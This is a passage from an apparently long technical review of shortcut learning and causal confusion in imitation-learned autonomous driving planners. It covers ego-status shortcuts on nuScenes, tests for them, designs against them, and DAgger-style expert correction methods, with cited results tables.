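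This works only under assumptions about the disturbance. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates hidden factors that the expert responds to from noise that the expert cannot see. It assumes that the noise is added to the expert's intended action and stops having an effect after a known number of steps. Without the first assumption, recordings can give only upper and lower limits on a state's effect on the action. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) adds a test for whether a proposed instrument is valid. A horn that the driver heard but the data lacks does not fit the noise assumption, because the driver stops on purpose.

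### Testing both accounts on driving

Codevilla and colleagues found that stalling increased with more recordings. This is consistent with the missing-data account, which calls for data from more kinds of situation, because the extra hours all came from the same small town.

Hidden causes could also have played a part, since the expert program had the exact positions of all vehicles and pedestrians. However, a hidden cause in the recordings should also affect the policy in the training town, and timeouts barely rose on empty streets there. The large increase came only in a new town with new weather, so poor coverage is the more likely explanation. Neither theory alone predicts that more data should make driving worse. A direct test would keep the number of hours fixed and vary the number of towns.

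*LEAD* offers better evidence that hidden information matters in driving. The study changed the expert program to ignore pedestrians and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view, and to drive more cautiously where the learner would be unsure, for example by slowing down at night and in heavy rain. It then trained the same network on the same amount of data. On routes of about two kilometres, the average driving score over three training runs rose from 22.5 to 34.1. On Bench2Drive's much shorter routes, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The expert drove about as well as before, so an improvement in its driving cannot explain the gain. But the experiment changed both what the expert reacted to and how cautiously it drove, so it does not isolate the effect of hidden information. *LEAD* attributes most of the learner's remaining gap to compounding errors and an inability to recover after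 leaving the route.

The right fix depends on the diagnosis. If the policy's input contains everything the expert acted on, the fix is recordings of rarer situations, a more capable network or a simulator for reweighting. The policy can keep the speed reading and past frames as inputs. If the expert acted on something the car cannot sense, more recordings will mostly repeat the same misleading association. The fix is then another sensor, an expert limited to what the car can sense, or training on the results of the car's own actions. An expert can be limited this way if it is a program, but not if it is a human driver, who will still hear horns.

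In a simulator, engineers can check which problem they have by retraining the policy on the same drives with the extra information the expert had. If the failures disappear, the missing information probably caused them. If they persist, the policy more likely needs different situations in its training data or a better network.

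## How are shortcuts found in today's planners, and do designs against them work?

A shortcut is a rule, such as repeating the last action, that scores well on the available data without solving the task. Many current planners can easily learn another shortcut because their inputs include the car's ego status, meaning its speed, acceleration, steering angle and sometimes its recent path.

Open-loop evaluation tends to hide this shortcut, like other misleading cues, because the recorded ego status already reflects the human driver's response to the scene.

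### A planner with no camera

The best-known case involves nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore. Researchers use it to score planners that propose a path for the next three seconds. They report the usual average distance from the human's path, along with the share of proposed paths that would have hit something.

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that received only 21 numbers. Twelve gave the car's position and heading at four recent moments, six gave its current velocity and acceleration, and three encoded the command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network had no information about the road or other traffic. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, two well-known planners that use cameras. Its collision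 rate was slightly higher than VAD's, at 0.19% against 0.14%, a difference of only two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

The network's error was 0.97 metres when its only input was the recent path. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, velocity to 0.35, and the command to 0.29. The command reveals part of the answer because researchers derive it from the recording. "Turn left" means that the human driver moved more than 2 metres to the left within the next three seconds. Zhai and colleagues call their network an "impractical toy" and present it as evidence against the test.

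In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment without the recent path, which they suspected of revealing the correct answer. They called their version Ego-MLP and scored all planners with the same code. They also measured how often the proposed path crossed the edge of the road.

| Planner | Cameras | Ego status | Error (m) | Collisions | Road edge crossed |
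|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | No | Speed only | 0.83 | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Without ego status, both camera-based planners had a larger error than a rule that continues straight at the current speed. That rule does well because 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving. Ego-MLP scores worse on the road-edge measure, as expected for a planner with no view of the road.

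A planner can also score better on the usual measures while being worse in other ways. UniAD has an optional last step that moves its planned path away from other road users. Li and colleagues found that this step reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. The road-edge measure is also flawed, because a planner that proposes staying still will rarely cross a road edge.

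Figures for the same planner also differ between papers. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) notes that VAD's published code computes both error and collisions differently from UniAD's. Comparisons are therefore safest between figures from the same table.

### From prediction error to driving

Even without an obvious shortcut, prediction error is a weak guide to how well a network drives. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a varied set of steering networks in CARLA and had each one attempt 25 drives. They compared driving performance with the error on held-out recordings. The strength of the correlation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.39 for squared error and 0.61 for absolute error. It was 0.65 for a cruder measure that checks only whether the network and the expert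 chose the same direction (left, right or straight).

Two networks with the same error could drive very differently. One reason is that small errors that alternate between left and right partly cancel out, while a steady error to one side eventually takes the car off the road. The expert program controlled the throttle and brake throughout, so these results apply only to steering.

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* treats open-loop scores as supplementary indicators of driving quality. Many researchers have added the newer benchmarks NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, but some still use nuScenes as their main test.

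NAVSIM uses real recorded scenes and simulates the car following its proposed path for a few seconds. It is non-reactive, meaning other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. The simulation therefore can't show whether another car would have braked when the planner cut in front of it. The planner also starts from a human driver's speed and position, so ego status remains informative.

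Bench2Drive tests planners in closed loop. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* reports that a camera-free network of the kind that did well on nuScenes completes none of the Bench2Drive routes. The network also does badly on Bench2Drive's recordings, with an error of 3.64 metres against 0.73 for UniAD. The easy scenes in nuScenes were therefore part of the problem, along with open-loop scoring. But Bench2Drive's images and traffic are simulated, and its success rate does not show why a planner failed.

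Simulators that learn traffic behaviour from real recordings could provide more realistic reactions, but they have their own faults. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) tested a simulator that normally controls every vehicle, including the car under study. When that car followed its recorded path instead, the simulation became markedly less realistic in about a quarter of 4,393 scenarios. In one, the car stopped as the light turned yellow and the simulated vehicle behind drove into it. A policy trained in this simulator could learn from such collisions not to stop at junctions.

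### Tests for a shortcut

An evaluator can give a planner false ego status and see how much its path changes. Li and colleagues tested VAD this way and also with blank camera images. With blank images, VAD could no longer detect any objects or road markings, yet its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. With the original images but the speed set to zero, the error rose to 6.16 metres. This suggests that VAD relies heavily on ego status.

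Both parts of this test can mislead. Blank images barely raise the average error if most scenes need only straight driving, so a planner might still use its cameras in the scenes where they matter. And a planner should respond to speed, because a car at 50 km/h travels farther in three seconds than one at 20 km/h. VAD planned to stay almost still when its speed input was zero, so its error was roughly the distance the human had travelled. Halving the speed input and raising it by half both produced an error of about 3.2 metres, as expected if VAD scales the length of its path in proportion to the speed.

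A better test gives the planner a false speed in a scene where speed should not affect the decision, such as waiting at a red light. The frozen-frame test by Chuang and colleagues came close to this, because it counted how often the policy switched from "go" to "stop".

Masking the object that should matter is a more direct test. If a planner brakes when a pedestrian is ahead and still brakes after the evaluator removes her from the images, it may be using another cue, or it may have a second good reason to brake, such as a red light. If it stops braking, it may be reacting to the odd look of the edited image, so the evaluator should also mask irrelevant objects and patches of background. A planner that responds to causes should change its decision much more often when the cause is masked than when something irrelevant is.

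Adding an irrelevant object tests whether a planner reacts to things that should not affect its driving. If a parked car on a side street makes the planner slow down, the planner may have learned to associate such cars with braking. Schofield and colleagues cite work by Roelofs and colleagues in which many models that forecast traffic movements were overly sensitive to objects with no effect on the car. It is hard to decide which objects are irrelevant, since a parked van can hide a child and slowing down for it may be sensible. Passing the test also shows only that the planner ignores that particular object.

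Evaluators can also compare how planners rank in open-loop and closed-loop tests. In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, a learned planner scored 0.52 in the open-loop test, while a simple rule that sets speed from the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.30. In the two closed-loop tests, the learned planner scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the rule scored 0.73 and 0.76. Such a reversal may mean that the learned planner is using a shortcut, but accumulating errors or the rule's departures from human driving could also explain it.

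Attention maps show which parts of the input a network weights most heavily. If a map centres on the car's past path while another vehicle cuts in, the planner may be relying on a shortcut. However, a network can give weight to an area that does not affect its decision, and researchers usually publish only a few chosen scenes. Attention maps are therefore more useful for suggesting which inputs to mask than for proving which ones the planner used.

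### Designs against the shortcut

PlanTF, the planner in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023), randomly drops parts of the ego status during training. Because inputs such as speed or acceleration may be missing, the network has to learn to plan from other inputs as well. An attention mechanism combines the remaining ego status. This resembles ChauffeurNet's erasure of the car's past positions, but it applies to the car's present state.

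The paper reports that its planner did better on nuPlan with only the car's present state than with its past motion, and best overall when inputs were dropped during training. Since nuPlan includes closed-loop tests, this is better evidence than a low error on nuScenes. But these results still measure driving quality, which could improve because dropping inputs reduces overfitting in general. Giving the trained planner false speeds would directly test its reliance on ego status.

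AdaptiveAD separates the two sources of information. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, argue that VAD mixes ego status into its picture of the surroundings too early, so the planning stage can use it without interpreting the scene. AdaptiveAD has one branch that plans from the scene without this early mixing and another that plans mainly from the car's own motion. A final module combines the two plans according to the scene. The researchers added the parts one at a time and measured the results on nuScenes:

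| Version | Error (m) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Single branch with ego status | 0.57 | 0.22% |
| Two branches | 0.62 | 0.15% |
| Scene branch also learns from the other branch's features | 0.58 | 0.08% |
| Combining module starts from a summary of the scene | 0.52 | 0.12% |
| Extra training to keep the map consistent with the plan | 0.47 | 0.12% |

Separating the branches, the main idea, made the error slightly worse, and the additions produced all of the improvement in error. Collisions fell with the separation, but only by a few test samples. The third version could also let ego status back into the scene branch. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that it is negligible because the route is so indirect.

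CausalVAD tries to estimate the effect of intervening on the scene, the p(A | do(X)) of the brake-light example. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, start from a standard formula called backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_z P(Y | S = s, Z = z) P(Z = z)

In this example, S, something in the scene, is a car ahead braking. Y, the driving decision, is the driver slowing down, and Z, the context that influences both, is whether the place is a junction. In invented data, junctions make up 20% of all frames but 80% of the frames in which the car ahead brakes. When it brakes, the driver slows down 90% of the time at junctions and 60% of the time elsewhere. Without any adjustment for context, the driver slows down in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84% of the frames in which the car ahead brakes. The formula instead weights each context by how common it is among all frames, which gives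 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 66%. The difference of 18 percentage points arises because cars ahead tend to brake at junctions, where drivers slow down more often anyway.

Nobody has labelled all such contexts in driving data, so Tang and colleagues run a trained VAD over the training set and group its internal features into 19 typical patterns, covering objects, road layout and the behaviour of other road users. Extra modules use these patterns to remove what the context alone would predict. The formula is valid only if Z captures the relevant context, and the 19 patterns may not. None of them represents the car's own speed, so any effect on the ego-status shortcut is indirect.

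On nuScenes, CausalVAD had an error of 0.54 metres, compared with 0.74 for VAD-tiny, the smaller version of VAD it builds on. Correcting only how the network classifies objects and road markings reduced the error to 0.63, and correcting only how the later stages combine information reduced it to 0.57. The results on turns are more relevant to shortcuts, because a planner that continues straight fails there. VAD-tiny's error was 43% higher on turns than on straight stretches, and CausalVAD's was 25% higher. On Bench2Drive, the success rate rose only from 14.2% to 19.4%.

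*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* produced a much larger gain by changing the training target. Besides replacing the expert's path with the lane's centre line where possible, it trains the planner to choose a lane and penalises paths that overlap with the predicted movements of other road users. Success on Bench2Drive was 48.6%, compared with 15.0% for VAD. The paper breaks down the gain using merging and overtaking scenarios:

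| Training | Error (m) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.87 | 14.9% |
| Centre line added | 0.78 | 25.4% |
| Lane choice added | 0.75 | 34.1% |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.77 | 54.2% |
| All three without the imitation loss | 2.89 | 33.4% |

The planner in the last row had more than three times the open-loop error of the imitation-only planner, yet it succeeded more than twice as often in closed-loop tests. The paper attributes the gains to better causal reasoning, but the added training also directly teaches the planner to stay in lane and avoid collisions. A planner could get better at both and still rely on ego status as much as before.

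GABRIL uses a different kind of extra information, namely where a human driver looks. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded people's eye movements while they drove in CARLA and played Atari games. They turned the gaze points into a soft mask over each image, including points from shortly before and after that moment. The training loss is

L = L_cloning + λ · L_gaze

L_gaze is the squared difference between this mask and a map of where the network's image features are most active, and λ sets its weight. The policy needs no eye tracker when it drives.

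In CARLA, GABRIL scored 8.2% higher than plain cloning on routes like those in training and 8.5% higher in new weather and lighting. The paper's headline figure of 76% comes from comparing this improvement with the next best method's. The researchers chose ten driving tasks for their potential to cause causal confusion. They trained only one policy per method, so chance in training could account for part of the gain.

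The Atari results are better evidence about shortcuts because the researchers deliberately added one, drawing the previous action on the screen as de Haan and colleagues had done. GABRIL scored 13.0% higher than cloning on average across 15 games with ordinary screens, and 27.1% higher with the added cue. The method therefore helped more when there was a misleading cue, but it did not remove the harm. In Demon Attack, for example, its score fell from 1,123 to 437 when the cue was present. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also say they did not design the method for the copycat problem, where the misleading cue lies in the sequence of frames rather than in one part of the image.

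### Higher scores or less reliance

AdaptiveAD and CausalVAD offer the most direct evidence on ego status, because their developers gave both planners false speeds. They call both much more robust than VAD, but how large the improvement looks depends on how one measures it:

| Planner | Error, true speed (m) | Error, speed set to zero (m) | Increase (m) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.61 | 5.54 | 4.93 | 9.1 |
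| AdaptiveAD | 0.47 | 4.08 | 3.61 | 8.7 |
| VAD-tiny | 0.74 | 6.94 | 6.20 | 9.4 |
| CausalVAD | 0.54 | 4.80 | 4.26 | 8.9 |

The AdaptiveAD paper emphasises that VAD's error rose by over 800%, but by the same calculation AdaptiveAD's own error rose by about 770%. The increase in metres is the fairer measure, since a low starting error inflates the percentage. By that measure, reliance on the speed input fell by 27% for AdaptiveAD and 31% for CausalVAD, so both planners probably get some speed information from their cameras, though they still depend heavily on the reported speed.

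Driving tests gave similar results. When the researchers set the speed input to zero on Bench2Drive, VAD kept 33% of its normal driving score and AdaptiveAD kept 40%. The gap was much wider when they set the speed to 100 metres per second (360 km/h) on nuScenes, with errors of 14.9 metres for VAD and 5.1 metres for AdaptiveAD. But no car in the data drives that fast, so this result mainly shows how each network handles an unrealistic input.

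These gains therefore partly reflect a modest reduction in reliance. The speed tests also compare only the finished planners with VAD, so they cannot show whether the separate branches or the causal adjustment caused the difference. Jiacheng Tang is the first author of both papers, and other teams have yet to confirm the results.

### Planners that explain themselves

Vision-language models take in images and text and produce text. Some developers hope that such a model will rely less on shortcuts in driving if it first writes out its reasons. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested this with five small open models. They trained one version of each model on accident videos to describe what happened and then choose to stop, slow down or keep going. They trained a second version to add a counterfactual step before choosing, explaining what would have prevented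 the accident.

The extra step mostly made the models more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 22% to 46% in cases where it should stop, but fell from 59% to 45% in cases where it should keep going. In videos without an accident, the model chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time with the step, compared with 25% without it.

Oh and Lee then removed parts of the video from just before the collision. People changed their decision most often when the cause of the accident disappeared. Qwen with the extra step changed its decision in 52% of cases when the cause disappeared, 55% when an irrelevant object did, and 52% when a patch of background did. The other models were similar, changing their decisions at most a few percentage points more often when the cause disappeared than when something else did. The extra step also did little to change how well the models' attention matched the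 object that caused the accident.

This is good evidence that the models' written reasons do not reflect what drives their decisions. However, a model whose decisions change half the time when a patch of background is removed may simply be unstable. Running the same unedited video twice would show how much of the change is random.

Oh and Lee conclude that the models learned a shortcut based on language, but their test with added text complicates this. If alarming words triggered the caution, text about a hazard should have increased needless stopping and slowing more than harmless text did. For Qwen, hazard text raised the share of such responses from 69% to 72%, while harmless text raised it to 79%. The extra step seems to have produced a general bias towards caution and sensitivity to any added text. The study covers only small models whose internal probabilities can be inspected, so larger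 commercial systems may behave differently.

The same bias could explain why other researchers have reported better driving scores from counterfactual reasoning. Most of nuScenes is straight driving, so a model can lower its average error there by turning less. In ordinary driving scenes, a model trained with counterfactual reasoning planned to move sideways by 0.3 metres or more in 3.1% of cases, compared with 8.9% for a model trained without it. When the human driver did move sideways, the first model planned to do so only 6% of the time, compared with 18% for the second.

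## Does it help to have an expert correct the learner's own driving?

A planner trained only on recordings of good driving gets no examples of what to do after its own mistakes. DAgger supplies them by letting the learner drive and asking an expert what it should have done. In simulators, where the expert is usually a program and crashes are harmless, this has often greatly improved driving. The method is harder to use with human experts and real cars, and it cannot correct a fault that the expert shares.

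### The procedure and its guarantee

Ross and colleagues set out DAgger as a loop:

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy drives. In some versions, the expert makes each decision with probability β instead, and β shrinks from round to round.
3. The expert labels every situation the car got into with the action they would have taken there.
4. The engineers add these labelled situations to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
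5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

With enough rounds, at least one of these policies satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + c

Here c is a constant that does not grow with the length of the drive, and u is again the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For the earlier drive of 1,000 decisions with an error rate of 0.001, Tε is 1, so the bound on the extra cost is about u. This is at most about 5 if the expert can correct any mistake within five steps. If one mistake can leave the car in a ditch for the rest of the drive, it can be close to 1,000, which is no better than the bound for plain cloning.

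The guarantee also assumes that the loss is convex, which is not the case for neural networks. It requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, which would be thousands in this example.

Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, point out that the guarantee concerns an average over the situations from every round. A car could do well on that average by following lanes and still be poor at avoiding collisions. They also cite a proof that the rounds need not settle on a policy with a low error.

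In practice, a few rounds of correction can be enough. Ross and colleagues had a person supply steering labels for Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Training on more laps of the person's own driving did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

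### How correction breaks the copying loop

In the earlier red-light example, the rule of repeating the previous action is wrong for only one of the 399 predictions in the expert's log.

Suppose a policy that follows this rule drives through the same scene. It stays still for all 100 green frames, and the expert labels each one "go". The car's previous action was "stop" every time, so the rule is wrong on all 100. In the pooled data, it is wrong on 101 of 798 predictions, or 12.7%. A policy that watches the light and misreads 1% of frames is wrong on about 8, so training now favours watching the light.

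Expert correction works only if the policy's input shows what the car actually did. If the engineers stored the expert's labels as the "previous action", 99 of the 100 new frames would show "go" followed by "go", and copying the previous action would again match the expert's labels in those frames.

The same frames help with the inertia problem. The original log had one example of a driver setting off from rest at a green light, and the pooled data have 101.

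Ross and colleagues saw something similar in Super Mario Bros. Their controller received the last four images and its own last six actions, and the expert was a planning program with full access to the game. After plain cloning, Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from a distance, so its demonstrations never showed how to get away from an obstacle at close range. More demonstrations did not help, but the controller learned to free itself in later rounds of DAgger. The experiment does not show whether Mario got stuck because the controller copied its own past actions or because it lacked examples, and DAgger would address both problems.

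### Asking a person for corrections

In the basic version of DAgger, a human expert turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car. Zhang and Cho (2016) note in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that people cannot drive well without feedback, so their labels are poor, and that constant labelling soon exhausts them.

According to *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), sharing control at random makes the car seem to respond late, and people may change how they drive or overcorrect. On a real road, it also leaves a half-trained policy in control of the car for much of the time.

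One way around the feedback problem is to change what the expert labels. *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (Ahn, Kim and Park, 2022) describes a method in which the expert clicks on the point in a camera image that the car should aim for, while the screen shows the path the car would take. Separate software turns the point into steering and speed. Clicking probably depends less on the feel of the car than steering does. The method was used on a real car in car parks, but it assumed that there were no junctions or moving obstacles.

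Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, reduces the number of queries to the expert. They train a second network, the safety policy, to predict whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. When it predicts a large difference, the expert takes over, and only those situations go into the new training data.

The experiments compared SafeDAgger with ordinary DAgger in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, using seven training tracks and three test tracks. The expert was a program with direct access to the car's position, heading, speed and distances to other cars. Both methods added the same number of examples in each of three rounds, but DAgger chose its examples at random from up to 390,000 labelled ones. The SafeDAgger policy improved faster than the DAgger policy, and after the third round it completed its test laps without leaving the track or hitting anything.

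The safety policy is also a useful safeguard. With it, even the first cloned policy drove perfectly, by handing over to the expert 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. But the expert in these tests was a program that could take over instantly, which a person cannot do.

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the learner drives until a human expert judges that it has got into an unsafe situation. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety without interruption, and returns control. Only the stretches the expert drives become training data, so the expert can always feel the car respond while providing it.

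Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. The policy received seven numbers, such as the car's speed and its distances to the lane edges and obstacles, so it did not have to interpret camera images. Each method started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 labels, and then collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. For the real-world trial, they used a real car with simulated obstacles and a safety driver. Over roughly a kilometre of testing each, the results were:

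| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little driving for firm conclusions, and the last two rows differ by only two events. In their simulations, which offer more support, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became erratic in later rounds, when the learner had control more often. Kelly and colleagues suspect the person's labels got worse as the car felt less responsive.

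The takeovers also showed where the learner was unreliable. The policy was a group of networks, and Kelly and colleagues measured how much the networks disagreed, which they called "doubt", whenever the person took over. They used these values to set a doubt threshold. In simulation, the finished policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in situations below the threshold and 7.5 when it started in situations above it.

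However, HG-DAgger probably does less than DAgger to stop the policy from copying its previous action. Once the person takes over, the car's previous action is the person's own, and it again nearly always matches the next one. In the red-light example, a takeover during the green phase adds one frame in which "stop" precedes "go", and then many in which "go" precedes "go". DAgger would add a frame of the first kind for every moment the learner stayed stopped. Kelly and colleagues did not test this, and their policy did not receive past actions as input.

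### Which corrections to keep

Labels take little effort to collect when the expert is a program, but training on all of them can make the policy worse. Prakash, Behl and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving*, ran DAgger in CARLA's dense traffic, starting from a policy cloned from 10 hours of driving. In the training town and familiar weather, the policy completed 46 of 100 drives after each of the first two rounds, but only 36 after the third. The researchers attribute the decline to the mix of accumulated data, since each round added far more ordinary lane-following than close encounters with pedestrians or vehicles. This could also help explain why, in the CARLA comparisons of copycat remedies, DAgger did worse than the best methods that used only recordings.

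Their version keeps only the situations where the learner's braking differs most from the expert's, because most failures involved too little braking. In the first round, this left about 2 hours out of 15. It also keeps the total amount of data at 10 hours by discarding original demonstrations at random. With both changes, success in the training conditions was 47, 60 and 58 over the three rounds.

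They also compared other ways to choose the situations, after one round from a common starting policy:

| Situations added | Training conditions | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 40% | 18% | 24% |
| Largest braking error | 50% | 57% | 33% | 26% |
| Largest error in all controls | 50% | 48% | 30% | 28% |
| Learner most uncertain | 39% | 36% | 23% | 27% |
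| Junctions and turns | 55% | 51% | 33% | 23% |
| Expert's own situations with the largest error | 51% | 54% | 23% | 26% |

Prakash and colleagues favour choosing moments by braking error, but choosing junctions and turns did nearly as well overall. The method in the last row does not use the learner's own driving. It did as well as the corrections in the training town but worse in the new town with familiar weather, so part of the benefit comes from concentrating on hard moments, much as keyframe weighting does. Choosing moments by the learner's uncertainty worked poorly, although disagreement between networks had worked well for Kelly and colleagues on their much simpler road.

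Another option is to disturb the expert instead of letting the learner drive. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations, so the recordings include the expert's recoveries. It adjusts the noise to resemble the trained policy's errors. On simulated walking robots, this lowered the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas DAgger ran policies that earned 80% less than the expert. That is an advantage for a real car. Noise should also weaken copying somewhat, because the action the car carries out no longer matches the one the expert intended.

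Kieto got a mild version of this effect by starting each CARLA demonstration up to 25 centimetres and 3 degrees off line. The resulting policy recovered from larger deviations in some drives, but Kieto does not claim it does so reliably.

Prakash and colleagues compared DART with their own method in dense traffic. A fifth of the demonstrations used to train the cloned policy in their comparison also contained simple, hand-set noise.

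| Method | Training conditions | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with hand-set noise | 45% | 39% | 23% | 26% |
| DART | 50% | 37% | 26% | 21% |
| Selected corrections, fixed amount of data | 62% | 60% | 34% | 25% |
| The same, combining the policies from all rounds | 66% | 56% | 36% | 35% |
| Expert | 71% | 72% | 41% | 43% |

DART did little better than hand-set noise. Prakash and colleagues explain that noise mostly pushes the car sideways, so the expert demonstrates how to return to the lane. It does not put the expert in situations where late braking has brought the car too close to a pedestrian.

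When the researchers repeated the training with five random seeds in the new town and weather, cloning averaged 14.6%, DAgger 17.8% and their method 27.0%. The last column, which seems to show no benefit from corrections unless the policies are combined, comes from only one trained policy per method, tested three times. The cloned policy in that main comparison may have done unusually well by chance.

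The corrected policy hit other road users much less often, and most of its remaining failures were timeouts. Prakash and colleagues attribute the timeouts to waiting at red lights and to blocked roads. Some timeouts could also be cases of inertia, since a method that selects for braking errors might teach a car to stop too readily.

### Experts with more information than the learner

In *Learning by cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained a teacher policy that can label any situation and a student policy that learns from it. The teacher imitates four hours of driving by CARLA's scripted autopilot and "cheats" by receiving an exact overhead map with all the vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. The student receives only a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. While the student drives, the teacher labels every situation with what it would do, including for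 commands the student did not receive, such as turning left where the route goes straight on.

They tested the contribution of each part in a new town with new weather and no traffic:

| Training | Drives completed |
|---|---|
| Student imitates the autopilot directly | 20% |
| Student imitates the teacher on recorded drives | 16% |
| The same, with labels for the student's own driving | 64% |
| Recorded drives, with labels for every command | 96% |
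| Both kinds of extra label | 100% |

Having an expert correct the student's own driving quadrupled the student's success rate when it was the only addition. Labels for every command raised the rate more, without the student driving at all, and correction then added only four percentage points. The demonstrations contained no noise, which helps explain why direct imitation did so badly.

The student also completed 85% of drives in dense traffic in the same unfamiliar conditions, compared with 67% for CILRS, the network with the speed-prediction branch. Those tests used an older version of CARLA in which the pedestrians did not work properly. In the next version, which was harder, the student completed 39%, its teacher 45% and the autopilot 59%. Much of the gap between the student and the autopilot came from the teacher's own limits.

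A better teacher can raise that ceiling. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) introduces Roach, a teacher that learned to drive in CARLA by trial and error. Besides actions to copy, Roach gives the student its estimate of how well the drive will go and some of its internal features. A student with one camera drove as well as its teacher in dense traffic. The paper notes that using Roach to label real driving would first require simulated road users that behave realistically.

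A teacher with full information can also react to things the student cannot see. If it brakes for pedestrians hidden behind vans, the student might learn to brake for parked vans.

Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, address this by limiting the expert to the student's field of view, as *LEAD* did for demonstrations. They also found that the expert's advice often came too late. They let a trained policy drive in CARLA until it hit something, then simulated the car following the expert's plan from moments before the crash. In about 30% of those moments, the plan still led to a collision. The expert, the rule-based PDM-Lite, usually responds to danger by braking hard along its original route, even when only steering would help.

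RoG-DAgger therefore gives the expert more options. It shifts the planned path sideways in small steps, briefly simulates each candidate and keeps only those that avoid a collision. In one set of drives, the expert takes over when emergency braking on the original path would no longer be enough. In another, it takes over after a collision or traffic violation, and the data also include better plans for the moments before. The expert also restarts a car that has made no progress for a long time, which gives the student examples of how to escape inertia.

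The researchers used this data to retrain SimLingo, an existing camera-based policy. Its success rate rose by 6.2 percentage points on Bench2Drive and increased from 55% to 66% on a test with unfamiliar situations. Its driving score on long routes doubled from 22 to 44. These gains come from all the changes together.

Other recent methods also build on takeovers in simulation. *TakeAD* (2025) first trains a policy to imitate the expert after a takeover, then uses preference optimisation to train it to favour the expert's choices over worse ones. Zhong and colleagues object that this mainly teaches the policy to recover from danger rather than avoid it. Their method did better than TakeAD on Bench2Drive and about as well as TakeVLA, which adds warnings such as "decelerate" to the moments before a takeover.

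### Takeovers on real roads

Cars with driver assistance already produce corrections whenever a driver takes over. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used 11,162 such takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each log covers 30 seconds before and after the driver intervened. One of the corresponding authors is at the Chinese carmaker Changan.

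A policy that imitates these logs directly learns the car's mistakes along with the driver's corrections. If the car is heading for a pedestrian and the driver swerves three seconds later, the recorded six-second path contains three seconds of the mistake followed by three of the correction, so the policy learns to correct late. Drivers also sometimes intervene when the car's plan was fine, so copying them can discourage good driving.

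Ren and colleagues therefore create alternatives to the recorded path. Some start the driver's correction earlier, in steps of half a second. Because an early swerve can take the car off the road, they also include the car's own plans and random variations of them. A separate network scores all the alternatives. It learns from the paths that people and the car took, but gives lower scores to recorded paths that include a takeover. If an alternative scores clearly higher than the recorded path, it becomes the new training target.

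They tested the policies in closed loop, in scenes reconstructed from real drives. The original policy succeeded in 70.87% of tests, direct imitation of the takeovers raised this to 75.30%, and their method reached 81.60%. Direct imitation gave about two-fifths of the total gain, even though the data included late and unnecessary corrections. The tests do not show how the updated policy drives on public roads.

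### Corrections and traffic law

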